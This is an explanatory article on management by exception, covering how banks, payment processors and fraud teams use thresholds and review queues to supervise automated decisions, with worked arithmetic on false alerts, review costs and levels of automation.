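# Management by Exception: How Organizations Supervise Automated Decisions Through Review Queues

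## What management by exception is and how an exception queue works

Management by exception is a form of supervision in which routine cases go ahead without the supervisor, who sees only those that depart from a set standard. In its computerized form, software scores every case an organization handles, lets most through and puts the rest in an exception queue, a list for a person to read. Banks use these queues to look for money laundering and card fraud, social media companies for posts that break their rules, insurers for doubtful claims, and welfare agencies for doubtful benefit payments. Companies that run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have begun to supervise them in the same way.

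### One alert, from deposit to closure

Suppose a retired teacher sells her house, and $400,000 lands in an account that has never held more than a few thousand. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) requires US banks to report transactions they suspect of involving crime. Large banks look for these with software that compares deposits, withdrawals and transfers with fixed rules, the account's own history or the accounts of similar customers. The teacher's deposit doesn't fit her account's history, so the software raises an alert, which is a case for a person to review. The federal banking regulators' shared handbook for bank examiners, the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, lists a property sale, an inheritance and a gift as legitimate events that can set off the software.

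An analyst then opens the alert. She checks the account records and the bank's information about the customer, perhaps searches the news, finds the house sale and writes down a recommendation. The file typically goes to one person or a committee for a final decision. If the explanation holds, the bank closes the alert and may keep little record of why. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, stated jointly with four banking regulators that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to report. If a bank does so anyway, a short statement is usually enough.

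If there had been no house, the bank would have had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the form a US bank uses to tell the government that it suspects crime in a transaction. The analyst needs only a reason to suspect a crime, since proving it is up to the police. The bank has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it cannot name a suspect. According to the FFIEC, this period starts once a person has reviewed the activity and judged it suspicious, not when the software flags the deposit. An alert that nobody has opened therefore has no fixed filing deadline, though regulators expect the bank to finish its review in a reasonable time.

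The teacher's alert involved nearly every part of an exception queue. The flagging system is the set of rules or the statistical model that scores each case. The threshold is the score or limit above which a case becomes an alert. Alerts wait in the queue, and those not yet reviewed form the backlog. A reviewer, with limited time and information, makes a decision that the organization has authorized him or her to make, such as closing the case, filing a report or blocking a payment. The unflagged remainder is all the cases below the threshold, which go through without review.

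An exception queue's effectiveness depends heavily on its threshold. The FFIEC describes a bank whose filter for suspicious cash flags customers only when they move more than $10,000 in a day. Banks must report cash transactions above that amount anyway, so people who want to avoid the report keep their deposits slightly under it, and the filter misses the customers it is meant to catch. A lower limit would catch more of them but also give analysts more to read, which tempts managers to set the limit according to what their staff can handle. The FFIEC tells examiners to watch for this and warns that banks should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to existing staffing levels.

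Four measures describe how well a flagging system sorts cases. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A bank processes 100,000 payments in a day, and 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind the system is meant to flag, is therefore 0.1 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,900 | 99,900 |
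| Total | 1,080 | 98,920 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be bad, here 80 out of 1,080, or about 7 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 1,000 out of 99,900, or about 1 percent. The false-alert share is the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, here 1,000 out of 1,080, or about 93 percent. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the false-alert share, and banks that complain about "false positives" usually mean the latter. A system with a false-positive rate of 1 percent can still waste nine-tenths of its reviewers' effort on harmless cases.

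The bank can calculate its precision from its closed alerts, but not its sensitivity, because the 20 frauds it missed are among the cases that nobody reviews.

### Taylor's assistant becomes a computer

Management by exception is older than computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", named it the "exception principle" in *Shop Management*, a 1903 work later published as a book (Taylor, 1911). He described the manager of a big company who is swamped by "an ocean of letters and reports" and feels he must initial or stamp each one, believing that this keeps him in touch with the business. Under the exception principle, an assistant goes over condensed reports first and points out whatever departs from past averages or from the standard. The manager can then grasp the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the time saved on policy and on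 judging the people under him.

Three features of Taylor's version have since tended to disappear. His manager received a summary of every element of the business with the exceptions marked, whereas a reviewer at a queue receives only the exceptions. The manager's assistant pointed out especially good results as well as especially bad ones. And Taylor did not propose the system to save on office staff. In *Shop Management*, he compared three large, successful companies, each with one clerk, foreman or other "non-producer" for every six or seven manual workers, with a notoriously ill-managed works that had one for about every eleven. He told managers not to fear having more office staff so long as they were busy and efficient.

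The principle was extended to machines in the mid-1970s, when engineers began to study supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process and a person oversees the computer. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace this work back to Taylor and observe that the assistant in Taylor's scheme translated conveniently into software. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a US National Research Council workshop, likened the computer between operator and process to "a knowledgeable human staff member". They wrote that designers were still novices at building systems in which a person "nominally directs and oversees" what a computer controls, and that industry and government were adopting such systems whether or not the science was ready.

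### Who acts first

How much a person oversees depends on what the computer may do before the person responds. The standard scale for this has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion, but the person still acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and must then inform the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

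Most arguments about human oversight concern levels 5, 6 and 7, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a bank's software flags a payment as doubtful, at level 5 the payment stays on hold until someone releases it. At level 6 it goes out when the veto period ends, so payments go out unreviewed if the reviewer falls behind. At level 7 it has already gone out, and the reviewer can only try to recover the money or take action against the account.

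The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" mark the same divide. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves (level 5), while one with a human on the loop acts by itself and a person may step in (levels 6 and 7). Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reports a simpler scale by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, which also separates a mode in which the person must concur from one in which the person can only veto. In their study of how people performed after automation failed, those who had been working by hand gave the highest share of correct responses and those who had worked under full automation gave the lowest, so the level of automation also affects how well a person can take over.

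An exception queue runs an organization at two of these levels at once. Suppose the invented bank above holds flagged payments for approval. The 1,080 flagged payments run at level 5, and the other 98,920 run at level 8, because they go through and nobody hears of them without going to look. If the bank tells its customers that it keeps a human in the loop, that is true of about 1 percent of its payments. Money-laundering monitoring usually runs at a higher level than payment approval. Its reports may cover a day's activity or a month's, so the money has normally moved before anyone reads the alert. Flagged cases there run at about level 7 with respect to the money, though a person still decides whether to file a report.

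In both kinds of queue, the threshold alone determines which level a case gets, so whoever sets it decides how much human supervision there will be, even when the setting looks technical. Dekker and Woods point out that a threshold alarm also makes a system "fully automated" until the alarm and "fully manual" after it. The person plays no part in a case before the alarm, must handle all of it afterward, and can disagree with the machine only by taking over.

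### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods also argue that people use the word "exception" for two different things. An anomaly is behavior in the monitored process that departs from a standard or from what people expect. An exception is a judgment that those in charge of the process are not handling a situation well, or soon will not be. In air traffic control, where they ran an experiment on controllers managing by exception, two aircraft on converging courses are an anomaly. The situation becomes an exception if the crews are not turning away, but if they have seen each other and are already turning, a supervisor may not need to act.

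Steelmaking provides an early example of supervisors who could see only the anomaly. According to a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks, cited by Dekker and Woods, supervisors of newly automated plants in the 1970s could see little of what the control system was doing. They could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the automation was already correcting it or whether stepping in would disrupt the correction, and they often let the problem grow.

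Most exception queues flag only anomalies, because those are what a threshold can measure. The teacher's $400,000 is an anomaly in her account. An exception would be something like a branch that opens accounts without asking where the money comes from, or a set of rules that has missed a new laundering method for months. No limit on deposit size will reveal either problem, and a reviewer who takes alerts one at a time would have trouble noticing them. Dekker and Woods cite research in which effective supervisors sought out information about how others were coping instead of waiting for reports. Reviewers working from a queue have little opportunity to do so.

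As a remedy, they propose a machine partner that keeps the supervisor informed of how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that the person can ask why and step in gradually. Software that forwards cases when its own score is uncertain partly does this, since uncertainty is a sign of difficulty. However, it does not forward cases it scores confidently but wrongly.

### The case for reading only the exceptions

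Despite these limits, the case for management by exception is still strong, starting with the time it saves. If the invented bank spent five minutes reviewing every payment, it would need about 8,300 hours a day, or more than a thousand full-time reviewers, who would find nothing wrong in 99,900 of the 100,000 payments. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 1,080 alerts takes 360 hours, or 45 reviewers, and each alert gets four times as long. Air traffic control planners reasoned similarly that traffic cannot grow without limit while a controller has to handle every aircraft individually, and that controllers do the most good where something unusual is happening. Earl Wiener, a cockpit automation specialist quoted by Dekker and Woods, told designers, "Don't clutter their world with reports, warnings, and messages of normal conditions."

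Without an exception queue, a reviewer is likely to end up like Taylor's swamped manager, who saw every paper but supervised very little. A person who must approve too many documents ends up approving them all, so the alternative to a queue is unlikely to be the careful human review of everything that critics sometimes imply. Regulators don't expect banks to review everything either. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and asks examiners to judge mainly whether the bank has a sound process for finding them.

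But a reviewer with too many alerts, too little information or no power to overrule the software is, like Taylor's manager, only putting initials on paper. Alarm fatigue, the decline in people's response to alerts after many false ones, pushes even a willing reviewer toward doing the same. Such a review is nominal, meaning that it takes place but has no realistic chance of changing the outcome. The levels of automation do not distinguish nominal review from real review, since a reviewer who approves every payment in four seconds is still formally in the loop at level 5. The design of an exception queue therefore does not guarantee supervision, which also depends on whether reviewers can and do change what happens and whether anyone checks the cases that the software let through.

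## Why most money-laundering alerts are false

An analyst who reviews money-laundering alerts spends most of the day closing harmless ones. The main cause is that suspicious transactions are very rare, so even a fairly accurate system flags more harmless transactions than suspicious ones. Crude software adds to the problem.

### The arithmetic of a rare crime

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a flagging system's precision from its base rate *b*, its sensitivity *s* and its false-positive rate *f*:

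precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a bank handles 10 million transactions a month and 1 in 10,000 is suspicious, which makes 1,000. Its software flags 80 percent of these and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The bank then gets 800 true alerts and 99,990 false ones, a precision of about 0.8 percent. Its analysts read an average of 126 alerts to find one that deserves a report, which takes 42 hours at twenty minutes per alert. The table shows the effect of changing these numbers one at a time.

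| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate of 0.5% | 800 | 49,995 | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate of 0.072% | 800 | 7,200 | 10% |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 99,900 | 7.4% |

Catching every suspicious transaction would barely raise the precision. To reach even 10 percent, the bank would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.07 percent, or one harmless transaction in 1,400.

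Nobody knows the real base rate. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1995 report to the US Congress that put laundering at 0.05 to 0.1 percent of transactions over SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a SWIFT Institute study based on 63 interviews, estimates that banks report less than 0.005 percent of monitored transactions, or 1 in 20,000. The example's 1 in 10,000 lies between the two figures.

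A bank can improve its precision by dividing customers into groups and more closely monitoring those where laundering is more common, as Govind Nair recommends in INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025). If 500 of the example's 1,000 suspicious transactions came from a group that made only 100,000 transactions, the same software would raise 400 true and 995 false alerts for that group, a precision of 29 percent.

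### From rule to report

Traditional monitoring systems consist of rules called scenarios, each of which describes a pattern associated with laundering. One common scenario looks for structuring, the practice of splitting cash into deposits small enough to avoid a report. Others look for sudden activity in a dormant account or for money that leaves as soon as it arrives. Each scenario has limits, such as an amount and a number of days, which a bank can set separately for each customer segment. A restaurant, for example, may be allowed to deposit more cash than a student before the software raises an alert. EY (2018), a survey of mostly European banks, found that at least ten scenarios were each used at more than half of the banks and that 74 percent of the banks tuned the limits by segment.

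Honest customers also start using dormant accounts again and move money quickly, so these scenarios flag many of them. Loosening a scenario flags more innocent people, while adding too many conditions makes it miss most of the crime. Redhead argues that banks have taken on a harder task than necessary. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, asks them to check whether transactions fit what they know about the customer. Most banks instead look for patterns of crime, though they have little confirmed knowledge of what laundering looks like in their data.

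An alert then passes through several stages of review. According to EY, a generalist first gathers information and dismisses obviously false alerts, and a specialist investigates the rest. About 67 percent of investigators work on the first step and 22 percent on the second. At DNB, Norway's largest bank, staff combine the surviving alerts about one suspect into a case, and experienced inspectors decide whether to report it. Jullum and colleagues studied a sample of 16,942 DNB alerts from 2014 to 2016. About 12 percent became part of a case, and 750, or 4.4 percent, led to a report to the authorities.

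### Where the 95 percent comes from

People who write about money laundering often say that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes* gives that range as an average, and *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) attributes 95 percent to "some statistics". Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a post on a software vendor's blog, credits a PwC report. The published industry estimates that Redhead lists come from four consultancies, EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, and the PwC paper is from September 2010. If Furst meant that paper, a figure still in use in 2026 dates from 2010 or earlier.

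Counts from banks' own records are better evidence. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* reports that these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. That ratio is only a rough guide to precision, because several alerts can lead to one SAR and some SARs begin with a tip from staff instead of an alert.

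Other counts come from EY's survey and from researchers who obtained data from single banks. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) uses alerts from an unnamed bank. The research review *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a US data set in which 34 of 6,113 alerts led to a report.

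| Source | Alerts from | Share that led to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute | 19 large US banks | about 4% |
| EY | Retail banking | 14% |
| EY | Corporate banking | 6% |
| EY | Wealth management | 1% |
| EY | Trading in financial markets | 0.2% |
| Jullum and colleagues | DNB | 4.4% |
| Eddin and colleagues | One unnamed bank | under 3% of flagged accounts |
| *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* | One US institution | 0.6% |

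The estimate that 95 percent of alerts are false is about right for many banks. It is too high for ordinary retail accounts and too low for trading desks, where EY found that monitoring systems often go a whole year without producing a suspicious activity report.

The false-alert share depends on what counts as false, even for the same set of alerts. In EY's retail banks, reviewers dismissed 76 percent of alerts at the first look, and data errors caused another 1 percent. A further 9 percent deserved investigation but did not lead to a report. The false-alert share is 77 percent if those count as useful and 86 percent if they don't. *We have the technology (but not the returns)*, an undated trade survey, found that only about 16 percent of firms put their false-alert share above half. A looser definition may explain part of the gap.

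Newer surveys have not settled the matter. Advisense's *Swedish Financial Sector Struggles To Harness AI Amid Skills Shortage* (2025) puts the share of false alarms at Swedish banks at 85 to 95 percent, but does not explain how it reached that figure. EY (2025) found that Nordic banks still struggle with high false-positive rates and expect more alerts over the next two years. EY's earlier surveys focused on the share of true alerts, but EY (2024) examined what drives and hinders changes in monitoring.

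### What a closed alert and a filed report prove

All these counts treat a closed alert as false and a SAR as true, but either label can be wrong. Fraud screeners can learn of fraud they missed, because a customer who loses money usually phones the bank. Laundering often has no victim to report it.

A closed alert means only that an analyst found an innocent explanation or too little evidence to continue. An analyst who learns that a retired teacher's deposit came from selling her house will close the alert. The analyst would probably do the same if the buyer had paid with drug money, because the buyer uses another bank and privacy law makes it hard for banks to share data. The alert would then be recorded as false even though laundered money had passed through the account.

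A suspicious activity report (SAR) records only a suspicion, not proof of guilt, and banks have reasons to file one when in doubt. Greg Baer, then head of an association of large banks, told Congress that compliance officers had "powerful incentives" to raise as many alerts and file as many SARs as possible, because a SAR protects the bank if the customer later turns out to be a criminal (Baer 2017). The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, similarly writes in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that banks have gradually lowered their standard for filing.

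Defensive filing distorts measured precision. If a bank starts to report doubtful cases that it used to close, its precision goes up, even though its software is the same and it has caught no more criminals. A bank that reports only on strong evidence will seem to have worse software.

Counting the SARs that helped the police would be a better measure, but there is little data on this. Among banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry. If that rate held at all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led an investigator to contact the bank. Redhead cites a 2017 Europol survey in which 10 percent of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value, and former senior officials who guessed that the share was 1 to 2 percent. An article published by ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, urges banks to tune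 their systems to the SARs that police used, not to all the SARs they filed, but police seldom tell banks which ones they used.

Alerts from employees are much more reliable than those from software. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 percent of employee alerts end in a report, and several police officers and regulators found those reports more valuable because they contained more detail. A cashier who refers a customer has already talked to the person and ruled out the obvious explanations, so laundering is far more common among referrals than among transactions in general. But staff see few of a large bank's transactions, so it also needs software.

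### What machine learning has changed

Many banks began by using machine learning to sort the alerts their rules had raised. Eddin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, built such a model using about half a million flagged transfers. They trained it on the older alerts and tested it on the most recent 30 percent. The model used summaries of each account's history, such as the total sent in the past week, and facts about its connections, such as how many other accounts it dealt with and how near it was to one known to be suspicious. It removed 80 percent of the false alerts and kept over 90 percent of the true ones. Without the data on connections, it kept only about 80 percent of the true alerts.

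If the bank in the running example achieved the same result, its analysts would read about 20,700 alerts a month instead of 100,790, but the share of true alerts would rise only from 0.8 to 3.5 percent. The bank would also lose 80 of its 800 true alerts. Because the model screens only transactions that the rules flag, it could not find the 200 suspicious transactions that the rules missed.

A model that scores transactions directly can find some of those. Jullum and colleagues trained one on DNB's data to predict which transactions the bank would report, and it outperformed the bank's existing system on transactions from a later period. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, reports that the model cut manual reviews by 51 percent while detecting 80 percent of suspicious cases. Many earlier researchers had trained their models only on reported transactions and randomly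 chosen ordinary ones. Jullum and colleagues found that leaving out the alerts that analysts had investigated and cleared could make the model worse. Without those alerts, a model learns to separate unusual transactions from ordinary ones, which the rules already do, but has no examples to teach it which unusual transactions are harmless.

HSBC first used machine learning to score the output of its rules, then made it the bank's main detection system, with Google as its partner. Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, described the change in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) and said the bank now finds more than twice as many SARs as it did with the old rules. According to HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, the bank checks about 980 million transactions a month, finds two to four times as much financial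 crime as before and has 60 percent fewer false-positive cases.

Google Cloud describes the same result as 60 percent fewer alerts, whereas HSBC's claim is 60 percent fewer false alerts. Suppose the old system raised 100 alerts, of which 5 were true, and the new one finds 10 to 20 true ones. On Google's figure, the new system would raise 40 alerts in total, for a precision of 25 to 50 percent. On HSBC's figure, it would raise 38 false alerts in addition to the true ones, for a precision of 21 to 34 percent. Either would be a large improvement. HSBC also found more crime, which a model that only sorts the rules' alerts cannot do.

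Other banks have been slower to replace their rules, partly because of a demand that any new system catch every case the old one caught, including those that led to reports of no use to anyone. The Wolfsberg Group calls this demand "No SAR/STR left behind" (STR, suspicious transaction report, is another name for a SAR). The group argues that banks should accept missing some cases the old system caught in order to find more valuable ones.

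Results from simulated data need more caution. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a model that found 64 suspicious transactions in simulated data with a precision of about 89 percent. But its average precision over all thresholds was under 5 percent, which implies that it missed most of the suspicious transactions. The researchers warn that the numbers do not carry over to real payment platforms.

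### When false alerts are worth their price

A high share of false alerts can still be reasonable. If a missed laundering network does enough harm, it is worth spending 42 hours of an analyst's time to find each suspicious transaction. The cost to banks is also smaller than their complaints suggest. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a US Government Accountability Office study of 11 banks, found that all Bank Secrecy Act compliance accounted for about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at the three largest.

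The same study found that more than 72 percent of surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new suspects or expand a case. Doubling the $5,000 threshold for reporting suspicious transactions would have cut SARs by 21 percent in 2018, and the agencies feared losing intelligence. These findings are compatible with a 4 percent follow-up rate because investigators can find an old SAR in the government's database and use it without contacting the bank.

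FinCEN reported that 90 percent of surveyed officials valued its data and that users searched its database 63.9 million times in a year. Critics, including the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, object that such surveys show only that the police like having the data. People who get something free will nearly always call it useful, and the number of searches does not show how many cases the data helped to solve.

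The police never see the alerts a bank closes, so the usefulness of SARs does not by itself justify the false ones. Analysts read false alerts only because they must do so to find the real ones. A system that found the same crime with fewer alerts would therefore be better for everyone, including the customers whom HSBC used to phone about legitimate payments. Banks have little reason to take risks to develop one, because a missed case can bring a fine, while a false alert takes up only an analyst's time. A bank may therefore set its threshold to protect itself from its regulator without asking whether the extra alerts help to catch anyone.

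## Setting the threshold in fraud screening

Firms that screen payments for fraud can put a price on most of their mistakes, but banks looking for money launderers seldom can. Somebody has to cover the loss from each fraudulent payment that gets through, and the merchant loses a sale when the software refuses a legitimate customer. A firm can use these amounts to work out where its threshold should be, and how much it loses if it has too few reviewers to set it there.

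### From score to decision

Suppose a customer buys a $500 camera from an online shop that uses the payment processor Stripe. Stripe's software examines more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment in less than a tenth of a second, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. It then gives the payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe allows payments that score below 65 and blocks those that score 75 or more. Payments in between also go through, but a merchant whose plan includes a review queue can have a person look at them.

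The card network has already approved the payment by the time a reviewer opens the camera order, so the reviewer can only let the sale stand or refund the money. This is level 7 on the scale of automation. Blocked payments don't enter the queue. A merchant who knows that a blocked customer is honest can put her on a list that prevents future blocks, but Stripe does not retry the blocked payment. People therefore review only payments of middling risk, while software alone handles the safest and riskiest ones.

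The bank that issued the card screens the payment too. Visa supplies a risk score within 20 milliseconds, according to *Minute by minute*, a Visa-sponsored article on Axios. Visa also sells issuers software that applies rules to the score, declines payments immediately and creates alerts for fraud staff within seconds. The camera purchase has to pass two thresholds set by different companies.

### How many orders people review and refuse

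Merchants check an average of 21 percent of online orders by hand, down from 25 percent in 2024, according to the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 merchant staff. Reviewers declined 18 percent of the orders they checked. That is more than four times the rate at which money-laundering alerts at large US banks lead to a report, though neither a declined order nor a report proves a crime. Merchants rejected 5.2 percent of all orders on suspicion of fraud, and 3.5 percent of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent.

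Merchants in the survey also estimated how often they mistake good customers for fraudsters. Sixteen percent put the rate at 2 percent or less, 38 percent put it between 2 and 5 percent, 27 percent between 5 and 10 percent, and 13 percent above 10 percent. If these are shares of all orders, merchants wrongly reject at least 3 percent of orders on average, which would be well over half of their rejections. Some respondents may instead have given the share of their rejections that were mistakes, a confusion that also affects banks' "false positives".

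Stripe reports that about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that it wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Stripe would wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if it stopped every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it cannot explain why some merchants do better on both. The council's members, mostly large firms, rejected 2.8 percent of orders and lost 0.6 percent of revenue to fraud, while large non-members rejected 5.2 percent and lost 3.9 percent. Members also reviewed fewer orders by hand, 8 percent against 22 percent. Better scoring is one possible reason, but members also sell different goods from the non-members, so their orders may be easier to judge. Only about 60 members answered these questions.

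### What a review is worth

A review is worth doing if it saves more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *r* the share of fraud that reviewers catch, *L* the loss that the firm avoids by stopping a fraud, and *c* the cost of a review. A review saves p × r × L on average, so the firm should send a payment to a person when

p × r × L > c, or p > c / (r × L)

Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the fraud they see, each fraud they stop saves $500, and each review costs $10 (twenty minutes at $30 an hour). The threshold for review is then a fraud probability of 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5 percent. At that threshold, 39 of every 40 payments are harmless, but the expected savings cover the cost of reviewing all 40.

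If the staff can handle only cases above 10 percent, the last review they do saves $40 on average and costs $10, for a net gain of $30. Reviewing the next case down the list would gain almost as much, but nobody has time to read it. A new reviewer who read 24 cases a day would at first save up to $720 a day more than they cost. That gain would shrink with each further hire and reach zero when the team was reviewing every case above 2.5 percent. A firm that sets its threshold to match its staff numbers will not notice the savings it is missing, because every alert gets a review.

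The loss also differs from payment to payment. By the same formula, the threshold is 0.25 percent for a $5,000 payment and 25 percent for a $50 one, so a single cutoff sends too many small payments to review and too few large ones. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the share of fraudulent dollars that a review budget captures. The formula also works only with true probabilities. A score of 65 may not mean a 65 percent chance of fraud, so the firm has to check how often past payments with that score were fraudulent.

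The rule extends to all three bands. On average, approving a payment costs *p* × *L*, and declining it costs (1 − *p*) × *H*, where *H* is the cost of refusing a good customer. Reviewing it costs *c* plus the average losses from fraud the reviewer misses and good customers the reviewer refuses. The firm should choose the option with the lowest average cost. The table uses the numbers above, on the assumption that reviewers wrongly refuse 3 percent of good payments.

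| Cost of refusing a good customer | Approve | Send to a person | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | below 2.6% | 2.6% to 7.9% | above 7.9% |
| $100 | below 3.2% | 3.2% to 44% | above 44% |
| $6,500 | below 34% | 34% to 98% | above 98% |

A merchant that counts only the lost profit on one sale might use the $20 row. The $6,500 row is much higher because it uses a weight from *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), which counts one wrong decline as much as 13 missed frauds because the customer may never come back.

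The same work shows how easily a firm can set a threshold that conflicts with its own cost estimates. Its fraud model, which had a false-positive budget of 0.15 percent, flagged 1,141 frauds and 190 good payments in the test and missed 2,923 frauds. The cost function counts each declined good payment as 13 missed frauds. If every flag is a decline, the total cost is 13 × 190 + 2,923, equivalent to 5,393 missed frauds, compared with 4,064 for approving every payment. At that weight, declining a payment lowers the cost only if the chance of fraud is above 93 percent, but only 86 percent of the model's flags were correct. The paper acknowledges that the budget and the cost function describe two different operating regimes.

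### Three ways to ration reviews

With a fixed risk threshold, the standard for flagging a transaction stays the same while the reviewers' workload varies. The weakness of this approach is that managers can see how many alerts the system raised without knowing whether anyone read them in time.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud screening for Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system. A Pix transfer is final within seconds, and in 2025 the official recovery procedure returned only 9 percent of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a doubtful payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the payment goes through if nobody has decided by then. The simulated banks sent payments above a fixed fraud score to analysts and blocked the highest-scoring ones outright. With six analysts, 2 percent of alerts expired unread and victims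 lost 12 percent of the money at stake. With three analysts and the same threshold, 77 percent expired and the loss rose to 32 percent.

Another rule raised the threshold whenever the queue grew. It did worse with six analysts, losing 22 percent, partly because it blocked nothing automatically. With three analysts, it let only 12 percent of alerts expire and lost 31 percent, about the same as the fixed rule. The size of these effects is uncertain because Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how long such reviews take and how accurate they are, as no public data exist on either.

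Choosing a threshold to reach a target precision can also mislead managers. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* aimed for 90 percent, and the model that came close caught only 3.3 percent of the suspicious transactions. Another raised no false alerts but caught 0.35 percent. A manager who saw only the queue would think both worked very well.

If a team reads a fixed number of top-scoring cases each day, its workload stays constant but its standard for review varies. For example, if the team reads 200 cases a day, the 200th might have a 2.5 percent chance of fraud on an ordinary day and a 10 percent chance during an attack with stolen cards. The daily report shows 200 reviews both times, but during the attack, cases with a 9 percent chance of fraud go unread without anyone having decided that they should. A bank that caps its alerts, as U.S. Bank did in its money-laundering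 monitoring, can loosen its standard in this way without changing any rules. Managers would see the change if the report included the chance of fraud in the lowest-scoring case read, which they also need to calculate the cost of understaffing.

A quota can also hide improvements in a model. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tested models for detecting money laundering at a fixed capacity of 200 alerts a day. A simple model and a much more complex one each caught about 91 percent of the 44 confirmed cases, although the complex one scored about thirty times higher on a standard measure of how well it ranked payments. A bank using the complex model could probably have caught as many cases with fewer alerts, but it would not discover this if its team always reviewed 200.

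Suppression rules mute repeat alerts. If a customer's rent payment raises the same alert every month and an analyst has cleared it twice, the bank may mute it for a year. This removes the alerts that annoy analysts most, and managers' reports show fewer alerts and higher precision. However, a muted case appears neither in the queue nor among the cases that scored below the threshold, so if a thief takes over the account and sends similar payments, the reports will not change.

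Such exceptions tend to accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. These exclusions were written into the rules themselves, whereas temporary mutes expire. Mutes without an end date probably accumulate for the same reason as exclusions, because people need to deal with a noisy alert right away but no one is responsible for removing the exception later.

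### Too early or too late

The cost rule treats each payment as one decision at one moment. But many frauds unfold over hours or days, and the evidence grows as the money left to save shrinks. Suppose a thief gets into an account holding $5,000 and starts with a small test payment. The chance of fraud may be only 2 percent, but a review is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $80. By the time only $100 is left, the chance may be 60 percent, but a review is worth just $48. A threshold of 10 percent would flag only the later payment.

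Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma in an air traffic control experiment. They showed four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot a static radar picture of a hypothetical future system in which crews choose their own routes and controllers handle only exceptions. Two streams of traffic were crossing. One aircraft had just reported a climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed, so nobody knew its height or whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base. The group had fictional rulebooks for the new system and no time limit.

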